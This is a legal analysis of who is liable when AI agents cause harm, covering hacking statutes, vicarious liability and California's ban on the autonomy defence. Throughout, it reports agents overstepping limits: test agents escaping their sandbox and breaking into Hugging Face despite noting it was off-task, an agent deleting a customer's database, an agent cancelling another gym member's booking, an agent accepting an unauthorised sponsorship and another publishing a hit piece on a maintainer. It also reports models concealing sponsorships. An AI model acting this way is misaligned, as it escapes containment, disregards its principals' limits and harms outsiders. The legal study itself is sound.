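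The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary people who use such tools into criminals.

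Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' control over "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September. The case continues in the lower court, and Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against its users.

The ruling leaves open what happens when an agent breaks into a system that nobody sent it to. The court limited its decision to the Assistant's use of Amazon's site and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. A user had sent the Assistant to Amazon, and the user's own computer made the connection. In the July break-ins, by contrast, OpenAI's agents were working for OpenAI in a test it had set up, and nobody had sent them to Hugging Face.

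Describing the agent as a tool could even hurt a developer, because it undermines the argument that the AI was the hacker. If the user is the one who accesses a site through a tool, then OpenAI, which was using the agents for its own test, would most naturally be the one that accessed Hugging Face. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at what software providers do, and to treat a provider as the responsible party once it crosses some still undefined line. A developer that runs its own agents for its own purposes should be well past that line, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

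The ruling also helps explain why the PocketOS deletion was probably not hacking. The agent was working for PocketOS, a Railway customer, and used PocketOS's own token. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who may use part of a computer system do not break the Act merely by using that part for an improper purpose. An agent that wrecks its own user's account will therefore rarely lead to a hacking charge, even if its instructions clearly forbade what it did.

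### What the American hacking law requires

Congress has rewritten the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act several times since Morris's conviction. It now protects almost every computer connected to the internet. The provisions most relevant to AI agents require different states of mind:

| Provision | What it covers | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Getting information through unauthorised access | Intent to access |
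| (a)(4) | Getting something of value by fraud through unauthorised access | Knowing access and intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending code or commands that cause damage | Knowing transmission and intent to damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Unauthorised access that causes damage | Intent to access, recklessness about damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Unauthorised access that causes damage and loss | Intent to access, nothing further about damage |

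The last provision preserves the rule from *Morris*. Victims can also sue under a separate part of the Act, but they must prove one of these violations and usually at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

What the agents did at Hugging Face fits several of these descriptions. They copied private code and credentials, which are information, and took control of a machine, which probably counts as damage because the Act defines damage to include impairing a system's integrity. Intent is the difficult part, because OpenAI intended its agents to break into the programs in the test, which it was entitled to attack, and that is not the same as intending them to enter Hugging Face.

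Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) sets out three situations. If a user tells an agent to hack someone, the user is guilty in the same way as someone who hacks with ordinary software. If a user gives a vague goal to an agent known to be good at hacking, a court would have to consider whether the break-in was so predictable that the user knowingly took part in it. If the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated, criminal intent is much harder to prove. The attack on Hugging Face falls between the last two situations because OpenAI gave the agents specific instructions, but the task was hacking and the company had already seen agents get around its restrictions.

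In the Anthropic incident, a real company had the same name as the invented target. This is closer to an ordered attack, because a prosecutor could argue that Anthropic intended an attack on a company of that name. But Kerr (2003), in *Cybercrime's Scope*, observes that most laws of this kind require defendants to know both that they are accessing a computer and that they lack authorisation. People who believe their target is fictional do not know that they need a real company's permission. The Senate committee that considered the 1986 changes also said that the law should not cover "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

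Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the task and then broke in. A human tester who did the same would have given prosecutors excellent evidence of intent. But under the Ninth Circuit's reading an agent is not a person, so it cannot "intentionally access" a computer, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. The messages could still help convict a person who read them during the attack and let it continue.

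### Was it reckless to run the tests?

Three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr suggest in *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) that a prosecutor or a victim could use the recklessness provision, (a)(5)(B), against the developers. They could argue that it is reckless to give a highly capable model hacking tasks with its safeguards deliberately disabled and some connection to the outside world. OpenAI's test environment was connected to software that fetched program files from the internet, and the agents escaped through that connection.

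Recklessness in criminal law usually means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk, which is worse than failing to notice the risk. OpenAI's decision to resume testing two days after agents had taken over an internal service supports an accusation of recklessness. A prosecutor could argue that whoever approved it knew the agents could get out of their environment and took that risk anyway.

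OpenAI could reply that it thought the environment was isolated and that it did not know about the flaw that let the agents out. Its leaders' ignorance of the earlier warnings is a better defence to a criminal charge than to a negligence claim. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew, but later courts have doubted that a company's intent can be proved this way.

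Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments and who approved any reduction in safeguards, because a documented analysis can rebut a charge of recklessness. The analysis would do so only if the company followed it. If a company accurately described the danger in a memo and then approved the test without precautions, the memo would be close to proof of recklessness.

Even clear proof of recklessness would not be enough. The provision applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage", so recklessness is sufficient for the damage but not for the access. It covers someone who breaks into a network to look around and recklessly crashes it. But if someone recklessly lets a program escape and it crashes the same network, they are covered only if they meant it to get into someone else's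 computer.

Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) in support of liability, but neither case fills this gap. In *Bowen*, a carmaker's remote software update allegedly caused unintended damage to a vehicle's system, and the court found that the owner had adequately alleged intent. Porsche meant to send the update to its customers' cars, just as Morris meant his worm to enter strangers' computers, though neither intended the damage. Because the access in both cases was intentional, the recklessness argument against OpenAI should fail on the facts known so far. The argument against Anthropic is weaker still, since Anthropic did not know that its test machines were online.

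A prosecutor might get around the problem with the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, which treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that the defendant believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. OpenAI left its monitors off during the tests, but that would count as wilful blindness only if someone did so to avoid finding out what the agents were doing. The case would be much stronger if internal messages showed that someone saw agents entering outside systems and let them continue. Alston & Bird add that earlier incidents and ignored warnings could affect the analysis, so a developer whose agents break out again would find it harder to deny what it knew.

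Hugging Face would have a good reason to sue under the Act if it could prove intent. The Act counts the reasonable cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems as a loss, so the company could avoid much of the argument about pure economic loss. It would only need to show that a violation was more likely than not, a lower standard than in a criminal trial. But it would have to prove the same intent as a prosecutor would, so negligence remains its more realistic claim.

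### The British law has a similar gap

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer with intent to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. The intent need not be aimed at a particular computer, so the offence covers someone who releases a worm to break into any machine it can find. But the developers in the July cases appear to have intended only access they were entitled to. In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), Mishcon de Reya therefore doubts that the offence applies and suggests that the law may not cover companies that are negligent or reckless in designing, containing or deploying such systems.

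Another offence, in section 3, covers unauthorised acts by a person who is reckless about whether those acts will impair a computer or its data. But the person must also know that the act is unauthorised. A tester who believes that an agent is attacking only permitted targets does not know this, so a British prosecutor would face much the same obstacle as an American one.

Mishcon de Reya raises the possibility of a new offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm online. There is a good case for criminalising reckless release. Dangerous driving is a crime in Britain even if the driver did not mean to hurt anyone, and a company that restarts a hacking test after clear signs that its agents can escape is behaving similarly. Criminalising negligence would be less wise, because it could discourage companies from looking for and disclosing their own mistakes.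 Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records and then published them, and a company would be less willing to do that if every wrong network setting could lead to prosecution.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security. Cohen and colleagues quote its fourth section, which directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. Those uses include "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

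The order directs prosecutors to pursue certain cases first, but it does not change what they must prove. Alston & Bird point out that it does not widen the Act. An executive order could not remove the requirement of intentional access, because Congress wrote it into the statute. Cohen and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that companies may now face liability that did not exist a few months earlier. The order makes an investigation more likely, but conduct that was legal under the Act in May was still legal in July. The order's wording also fits a criminal who uses an agent as a weapon better than a developer who loses control of one.

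No prosecution over the July break-ins has become public. Alston & Bird wrote on 30 July that there were no cases on criminal liability under the Act for hacking by autonomous agents. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reported in August that no court had decided how to determine intent when an AI program causes an intrusion. The lawsuits that LASST and California have since brought against OpenAI are civil. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so they could still act if investigators found evidence that someone knew what the agents were doing. They are more likely to start with a defendant who told an agent to break in, because a court would not then have to find intent behind a choice that no person made.

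## Employees who disobey, and whether the same rule fits AI agents

In 1862, an English court held a bus company liable for a crash caused by driving the company had forbidden. *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* remains a leading example of vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongdoing. Some legal scholars want a similar rule for AI agents, so that victims would not have to show intent or carelessness behind an act that no person chose.

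### The bus driver who blocked a rival

London's horse-drawn buses competed for passengers on the same roads. One company gave its drivers a card telling them not to race or obstruct other buses. One of its drivers pulled across the road anyway to stop a rival from passing, and the rival's bus overturned. The company argued that it could not be responsible for something it had expressly banned.

All but one of the appeal judges disagreed. The driver's job was to drive the bus and win passengers, and the jury could conclude that he had blocked the rival as a misguided way of doing that job. The company would have escaped liability if he had acted for some purpose of his own. James Willes, one of the judges, wrote that "the law is not so futile" as to let employers avoid liability by giving secret instructions.

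The company could enforce the instructions on the card by supervising its drivers and dismissing those who ignored them, while the owner of the overturned bus could not. The company also earned the fares that aggressive driving brought in. If the card had been a defence, employers would have printed one and had little reason to check whether anyone obeyed it.

Some prohibitions do protect an employer from liability. In *Plumb v Cobden Flour Mills* (1914), the House of Lords distinguished bans that limit what work an employee is hired to do from bans that limit how the work is done. In *Iqbal v London Transport Executive* (1973), a bus conductor who was forbidden to drive moved a bus and caused an accident. His employer was not liable because driving was not part of his job. But in *Rose v Plenty* (1976), a milkman broke his employer's rules by letting a 13-year-old boy help on his round,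 and injured the boy by driving carelessly. The employer was liable because the milkman was still delivering milk.

An AI agent that pays invoices when it was only told to sort them resembles the conductor. A coding agent that deletes a database while trying to fix a login, as happened at PocketOS, is more like the bus driver.

### Frolics, and harm that comes with the business

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, employees act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or anything else under the employer's control. They act outside it when they follow an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge called this a "frolic". If the bakery's driver turns off the route to buy a coffee and hits a cyclist, the bakery probably still has to pay, because a small deviation is only a detour.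 The bakery probably doesn't have to pay if the accident happens while the driver is taking the van to the seaside for the weekend.

This test depends on the employee's purpose, so it is hard to apply when the employee had no sensible one. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk Coast Guard sailor was returning at night to his ship in a floating dry dock. He turned the wheels that controlled the dock's valves, for no clear reason. Water flooded in, the ship fell against the dock's wall and part of the dock sank. The sailor was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but the Second Circuit still held the government liable. It reasoned that a business cannot fairly disclaim accidents that are characteristic of its activities, and that sailors crossing a dock to reach their ship were likely to do some damage there. The government would not have been liable if he had set fire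 to the bar where he had been drinking.

English courts ask whether the wrong was closely connected with the employee's authorised work. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an internal auditor published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court held that his employer was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the supermarket.

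An AI agent has no personal business to pursue, and its unsanctioned acts are usually mistakes or bad ways of doing the assigned task. If courts applied the employee tests to agents, the frolic exception would therefore rarely protect whoever deployed the agent. *Bushey* would be easier to apply than a test of purpose, because a court could decide the case without determining the agent's purpose. It would only have to ask whether this kind of overstepping is a typical risk of using such agents, and experiments with agents have repeatedly shown that it is.

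### Contractors, and the authority to make contracts

Clients are not usually liable for an independent contractor's wrongs, which is why Meta might benefit from blaming Irregular. The main difference from employment is that an employer controls how the work is done, or has the right to, while a client buys a result. If a roofer drops a tile on a passer-by, the passer-by normally claims from the roofer, not the homeowner. The roofer runs a separate business and can buy insurance for this risk.

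Vicarious liability concerns wrongs such as careless driving. In contract law, whether an employee's promise binds the employer depends on the employee's authority. Suppose the bakery sends an assistant to buy flour and forbids spending more than £500. The assistant has *actual authority* to do what the bakery has asked and anything else the assistant reasonably understands the bakery to want, which does not include buying a £5,000 oven. But the assistant may have *apparent authority* if the bakery's own conduct has led the seller to believe that the assistant may buy ovens, for example by giving the assistant the title "purchasing manager" and paying for earlier orders. The assistant merely telling the seller so is not enough. The bakery can also *ratify* the purchase by accepting the oven once it knows the facts.

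A prohibition therefore has more effect in contract than it did in the bus company's case. It removes actual authority, and a seller who knows about it cannot rely on apparent authority either. A limit kept secret from the seller does not prevent that reliance. If the assistant had no authority of any kind, the seller can usually sue the assistant personally for wrongly claiming to have it, but when the agent is an AI, there is no such person to sue.

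### The gym's waiting list

In April 2026 a Melbourne man named Andrew used an AI agent to get into Pilates classes that were often full. The agent ran on OpenClaw with the model Claude Opus 4.6, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. It told him it had manipulated the booking system to reserve classes months in advance, against the gym's rules. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the system did not check who was cancelling a place, and removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. He asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, but it could not, so he had it write a security report and alert the gym. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* treats the hack as alleged,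 which is sensible because the details come mainly from Andrew and the agent's messages.

A human assistant who did this would almost certainly have acted within the scope of the job. Andrew wanted to move up the list, and the assistant would have removed a competitor to help him, much as the bus driver did. Andrew had not forbidden this, and *Limpus* suggests that he would have been liable to the customer who lost a place even if he had. The harm was also characteristic of the task, because a person can move up a waiting list only if someone ahead leaves it or loses their position.

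The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* describes "something of a legal vacuum" and quotes technology lawyer Hayden Delaney, who points out that only a legal person can be liable. That rules out a claim against the agent, but Andrew, the gym and the companies that supplied the software are all legal persons. Even without a rule like the one for employers, the displaced customer could argue that Andrew was careless. When he asked about the waiting list, he already knew that the agent had bypassed the gym's booking limit, so he had reason to expect it to break other rules.

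The customer's main difficulty would be proving a loss, since a place on a waiting list for a Pilates class is worth almost nothing. The gym might have a contract claim if its terms forbid members from interfering with bookings, but it had left the cancellation function unprotected.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, responded by advising people to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review and approve their actions, especially when other users might be affected. A court would not judge Andrew's conduct in April by advice from August, but someone who ignored that advice now would have less of an excuse.

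### The Davos sponsorship

In January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a tiny start-up in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent messaged people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a corporate sponsorship that would cost Heyneman 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The Star's *AI agents* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, reports that this went against his original instructions. Heyneman could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

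The dispute was about a promise, so the rules on authority would apply. If a human assistant had made the deal, Heyneman would have had a good defence. The assistant would have lacked actual authority. To establish apparent authority, the organisers would have needed to show that Heyneman himself had led them to think the assistant could commit him to such a payment. A message from an assistant they had never dealt with would probably not have been enough.

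He may be in a worse position because he used software. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, a program can form a contract for its user even if no person reviewed the terms. If the agent wrote from Heyneman's own account, the businessman could reasonably have taken its messages for Heyneman's. The law would then treat the promise as coming from him, and the organisers would not need to prove anyone's authority. A private instruction not to spend money would be no answer. (A Swiss court might apply Swiss law, but it would also have to decide whether to treat the messages as his own.)

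Heyneman's defence would be stronger if the agent had identified itself as AI, because the organisers would then have had a reason to check with him before relying on such a large promise. A user can also have every message state that the agent cannot agree to payments, which would do far more to prevent an unwanted contract than putting the same words in the agent's private instructions.

Shortwave, the company behind the agent, could have prevented the problem with a technical limit. Its chief executive told the New York Times that users might let an agent draft any number of emails but require it to check with them before sending one. Heyneman would have little basis for a complaint if the product offered him that setting and he ignored it. If it didn't, he could argue that Shortwave knew of a simple safeguard and left it out. His damages would still be small, because the €4,000 bought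 him entry to an event he wanted to attend.

### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a minor performance improvement to Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, rejected the change. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice, as the programmer Willison (2026) recounts.

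The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the operator's statement and the file that set the agent's personality. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog often and respond on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down. It also told the agent "Don't be an asshole" and not to leak private information, but called everything else "fair game".

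The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without such direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His main evidence is a record of GitHub activity, in which he found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that period.

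A human employee with these instructions would probably have been acting within the scope of employment. The operator had asked for blog posts and replies, and the attack was a reply to someone who had rejected the agent's work. "Don't be an asshole" limits how the job is done, so under *Limpus* it would not protect an employer. A human might have written the post out of personal anger, which would make the case more like the supermarket leak. Angry text from a model does not show that it had a grievance of its own.

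Shambaugh would not necessarily need the employee comparison to hold the operator liable. The operator had encouraged the agent to be combative, discouraged it from asking questions, let it publish without review and left it running for six days after the attack. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California court held that a tavern owner could be liable for a defamatory message on a toilet wall if he knew about it and did not remove it within a reasonable time. The operator's position would be similar once Shambaugh had complained publicly. Shambaugh would still have to prove that the post contained false statements of fact, not just insults.

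The rule against being unpleasant would be weak evidence that the operator took care, because it was vague and the agent could edit the file it was in. The operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. This would be like letting an employee rewrite the company's code of conduct and never checking the new version.

The operator could have switched the agent off, removed its access to the blog or required approval for each post. A later comment from the agent's account wrongly claimed that an operator can only add a note to the prompt, and so has less control than a boss, who can retrain or dismiss a subordinate.

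A harder problem for Shambaugh is that he does not know who the operator is. An injured cyclist can usually identify the bakery from the van, but nothing about this agent's account revealed who ran it. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh therefore calls for rules that make agents traceable to their operators. Without such rules, operator liability would be of little use to victims.

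### An agent is not quite an employee

Under the Restatement, a program is an instrument, and if it malfunctions, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrument, even if nobody anticipated the malfunction. Someone whose hedge trimmer breaks and injures a neighbour is liable if they used it carelessly, but not automatically. A user who had forbidden an agent's act could therefore offer the ban as evidence of care, which the bus company could not do.

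Agency also requires consent under the common-law definition quoted in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), and a program cannot consent in this sense. The comparison can still be useful. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) observe that computer scientists and lawyers both worry about incomplete instructions and about how to make an agent do what its principal wants and no more. They find that computer scientists have given much less thought to loyalty and to the outsiders an agent deals with, which are central to agency law.

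A more technical problem is that vicarious liability normally requires a wrong by the employee. The café must show that the bakery's driver was careless before it can make the bakery pay. An AI agent owes no legal duties, so it commits no wrong for which its user could be held liable. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a person who did the same thing would have committed a wrong. That test would work well enough for a deleted database, where the court could compare the act with what a careful engineer would have done, but it would work badly for fraud, which depends on what someone knew.

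Cheong, Hua and colleagues add in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that liability cannot deter an AI agent, because it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. This is true, but it is a weak objection to making the user pay. Many employees could not pay for the damage they do at work either, which is one reason for making employers liable. Liability gives employers a reason to choose staff carefully and supervise them, and it would give a company that deploys agents a reason to restrict what they can do. Unlike an employer, the company would have no employee from whom to recover the money, but employers rarely use that right.

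In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior argues for treating an AI like an employee and the person or company it works for like an employer, without making the AI a legal person. That person or company would be liable even if nobody could show that they had been careless. Victims would benefit most, because they would not need to understand how the model worked or find the decision that went wrong.

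The analogy with employees is most convincing for a business that uses agents to make money, because it chooses the tasks, profits from their speed and can spread the cost of accidents across its customers. It is less convincing for a private person who asks an agent to book a class. Households that employ a nanny or a driver can be vicariously liable too, but they can interview the person and ask for references, while most users have no comparable way to check a model.

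### When the user is not the only boss

A user controls only part of what an agent does. Cheong and colleagues point out that the developer, the company that hosts the model and the application maker also shape its behaviour, often through instructions the user never sees. They cite a study in which most of the 23 models tested recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. A user's instruction to find the lowest price may therefore conflict with someone else's instruction to sell. They conclude that the law's usual picture of one principal and one agent does not fit AI agents.

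In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) calls those who influence an agent from behind the scenes in this way "shadow principals". Lee argues that they undermine the goals of agency law, and that the law's tools for dealing with them are inadequate but should be adapted rather than abandoned. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a review of Kolt's article connects the difficulty to the old problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

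English employment law has a partial answer, because businesses often lend workers to each other. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who injured someone. The firm that hired the crane could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the controls. The House of Lords held that the harbour authority was still liable as his employer. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), the Court of Appeal held two businesses vicariously liable for the same worker, because both had been entitled to control how he worked.

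These cases suggest that the employer rule could sensibly be adapted to hold liable whoever controlled the agent's method. Andrew told his agent what he wanted but did not design how it looked for solutions. On the reasoning in *Mersey Docks*, responsibility for a dangerous method would tend to fall on the company that supplied the agent. If Andrew and the supplier both had real control over the method, *Viasystems* would allow a court to hold both liable. Andrew's case is difficult because OpenClaw is free, open-source software that he chose to run himself, so he had more control than someone who subscribes to a finished product.

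Kolt uses agency law mainly to diagnose problems. An agent knows more than the human principal, has discretion and may not be loyal. Principals usually respond with incentives, monitoring and punishment. Kolt doubts that these will work well on AI agents, whose decisions are hard to interpret and which can act too fast for a person to follow. This makes a prohibition less useful than it would be with an employee, who has a salary and a job to lose.

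### Yao's framework and the "Reasonable Agent"

Yao (2026) proposes in *Acting with AI* that courts use the agent's log to find where its actions departed from what the user had authorised. A court would first ask whether a person had set an overall goal and whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act. It would then ask whether the act was within the agent's permissions and whether the agent needed confirmation, for example because the act was irreversible or affected outsiders.

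Yao compares the user to the client of an independent contractor when the chain connects the goal to the act. Such a client chooses the goal but not the means, so the user is not automatically liable. The companies behind the agent may be liable if they let it take a high-risk step without confirmation. Yao puts the Davos sponsorship in this category, and the gym cancellation probably belongs there too.

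Yao uses the term "autonomous drift" for cases where the agent replaces the user's goal with a different one, and compares it to an employee's frolic. In these cases the user owes nothing, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. Yao's main example, based on lawsuits against Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that gradually moves from ordinary conversation to encouraging self-harm. The attack on Shambaugh combines both categories, because the operator had authorised blogging but the agent turned it into a personal attack.

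The contractor comparison has a serious weakness because employment depends on the right to control the work, even if the employer never uses it, and most users can interrupt an agent or take away its access at any time. The comparison could also reward people for supervising as little as possible, as Rathbun's operator did. Yao partly avoids this problem by making an operator's liability depend on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether the operator ignored warnings. The comparison also doesn't settle the whole Davos dispute, because the organisers' claim to the price would depend on whether a contract existed, not on who had been careless.

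"Autonomous drift" may also be hard to prove. A driver who goes to the seaside has a purpose of his own, but an agent that seems to have a new goal may only be pursuing the old one in a bad way. Rathbun's post could be a departure from the job of contributing code or an attempt to pressure Shambaugh into accepting the code. Much depends on which it was, so both sides would argue over the log in detail, including goals that the model stated in generated text.

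Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard is more practical. Despite its name, it judges how companies design an agent, not how reasonably the agent behaves. Companies would have to require confirmation before high-risk actions, show users how certain a recommendation is and where it came from, check during long tasks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. If records were missing, a court could hold that against whoever controlled them. Yao acknowledges that people may start approving confirmation requests automatically, so a company should not escape liability merely because its product displayed one.

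### What a clear prohibition would change

Suppose Andrew had told his agent, "Never cancel or change anyone else's booking", and it had done so anyway. These writers' views imply different results, though none of them discusses this exact case.

| View | Who would compensate the displaced customer | Effect of the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement: a program is an instrument | Andrew if he was careless, or possibly a supplier | Some evidence that he took care |
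| Lior: the user resembles an employer | Andrew, even if he was careful | None, because the agent was doing his task |
| Yao: the user resembles a contractor's client | Mainly the companies behind the agent, if it did not need confirmation | Strong evidence that he never approved the method |
| Lee: others also direct the agent | Andrew, the companies that influenced the agent, or both | Shows his wishes, but other influences may have outweighed them |
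| Cheong and colleagues: agency law does not fit | Whoever new rules make responsible along the supply chain | Little, since software cannot owe a duty to obey |
| Kolt: agency law identifies the problems | No fixed answer | Little without monitoring and enforcement |

The displaced customer should not be worse off because the agent was told in a private chat not to do what it did. The reasoning in *Limpus* applies even more strongly here, because a ban takes seconds to type and the agent may not follow it. Whether Andrew should have to pay even if he wasn't careless is a separate question, and a private user usually shouldn't.

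The prohibition should matter more in a dispute between Andrew and a company that sold him the agent. If he had paid for a finished product, given it a clear order and received no warning that it might disobey, the company should bear most of the loss. He could not have seen why the order failed, but the company could have made the software ask him before changing another person's booking.

Users who want more protection have to limit the job itself, as London Transport did by not making driving part of its conductors' work. Suppose Andrew had let the agent read the class timetable but given it no way to make or cancel bookings. If it had then broken into the system, he could say that booking was never its job. He would also have a much stronger defence against a claim that he had been careless.

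## California's ban on blaming the AI, and proposals to hold the AI itself responsible

Since 1 January 2026, California has banned the autonomy defence, in which a company sued over an AI agent's act argues that the agent acted on its own, so nobody else should pay. Some scholars would instead make the AI itself responsible, by treating it as a legal person or giving it money to pay claims.

### Whom the ban covers and what it forbids

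California's legislature passed the ban as Assembly Bill 316. The final Assembly vote was 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The ban is now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code and applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. These defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

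Those three verbs cover almost everyone between the developer and the user, including private individuals. In the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic developed the model, Anysphere built a product on it and PocketOS used it. Railway did none of these things with that agent, so it could still argue that the agent acted alone, but this would help it very little because the complaint against it concerns its own software. The position of Irregular, which supplied the environments for Anthropic's and Meta's tests, is less clear, because a court would have to decide whether supplying a test environment counts as using the AI.

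The law also defines AI broadly, to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The agents in Emergence AI's town would qualify, although the fires they set harmed no one who could sue.

The Assembly privacy committee's analysis describes the ban as a rule for civil cases, so prosecutors must still prove intent in a hacking case. The ban may also not apply where a contract chooses another state's law. Anysphere's terms specify Texas law, so PocketOS might be unable to use the ban against Anysphere. The ban also refers to "harm to the plaintiff," which fits a private victim better than a state, so it is unclear how much the ban would help in California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

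### Why this is not strict liability

Defendants can normally argue that an independent event, such as a burglary, broke the link between their carelessness and the damage. According to the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the bill stops them from treating the AI's own conduct as an event of this kind. It leaves other arguments available. After an agent deletes a customer's data, for example, a defendant's options would be roughly these:

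| Argument | Does section 1714.46 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to do it, so we are not responsible | No |
| We took reasonable care | Yes |
| Nobody could have foreseen this kind of loss | Yes |
| A failing disk would have destroyed the data anyway | Yes |
| The hosting company was also careless | Yes |
| The customer should have kept a backup | Yes |

TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability. It and the California Chamber of Commerce also warned that judges might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. In September 2025, the legislature added a clause that expressly protects evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Even before this change, the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis had noted that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims. One supporter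 complained that the bill did nothing to make cases easier to prove.

Courts may still have trouble with foreseeability. They should follow the bill's text as amended in September over the Assembly's final analysis, which was written months earlier and suggests that the bill would also stop defendants from arguing that an AI "acted unforeseeably". But the barred argument, that the agent made its own decision, differs little in practice from the permitted one, that nobody could have predicted the result. A defendant could use the same log as evidence for either, so judges may have to tell juries which argument it can support.

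### A defendant who still wins

Suppose a garden centre in Fresno lets an AI agent run its irrigation and tells it never to water at night. One night the agent opens a valve to save some wilting plants, and the water ruins $40,000 of stock in the shop next door, which sues for negligence.

The garden centre's lawyer first argues that the agent ignored its orders and made its own decision. The judge rejects this argument because of section 1714.46. The lawyer then shows that the garden centre had backed up the instruction with a cut-off that closes the valve after ten minutes regardless of what the agent does, and that an engineer had inspected the device a month earlier. The cut-off failed because of a hidden manufacturing fault. The agent had also worked for a year without watering at night.

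The jury decides that the garden centre took reasonable care, so the shop loses. Under strict liability, the garden centre would have owed $40,000. The shop might still recover the money from the maker of the defective cut-off.

The result would probably be different if staff had seen the agent watering at night a week earlier and done nothing. The Assembly's analysis gives a similar example, in which a company sells navigation software without testing how it handles roadworks, and a self-driving car accelerates at a road closure and injures a pedestrian. The company is liable because it skipped the tests, regardless of what the software "decided".

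### The ban's first year, and other states

No court is publicly known to have ruled on section 1714.46. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court is coordinating twelve cases about psychological harm that the plaintiffs attribute to ChatGPT. That court could have an early opportunity to rule on the section, but it might first have to decide whether the ban applies to events before 2026.

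Defendants may also rarely use this defence. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have tried it, but the Senate's floor analysis found no case in which it succeeded. The only attempt the analysis cites was by a Canadian airline. Defendants in AI cases have preferred other arguments, such as free speech and the federal law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts.

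The ban may matter more in cases that never reach a judge. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored the bill, argued in a letter that without the defence, companies would find it harder to bully some injured people out of suing. This is plausible because a small claimant may give up when a large company raises a new legal theory that would take years to test.

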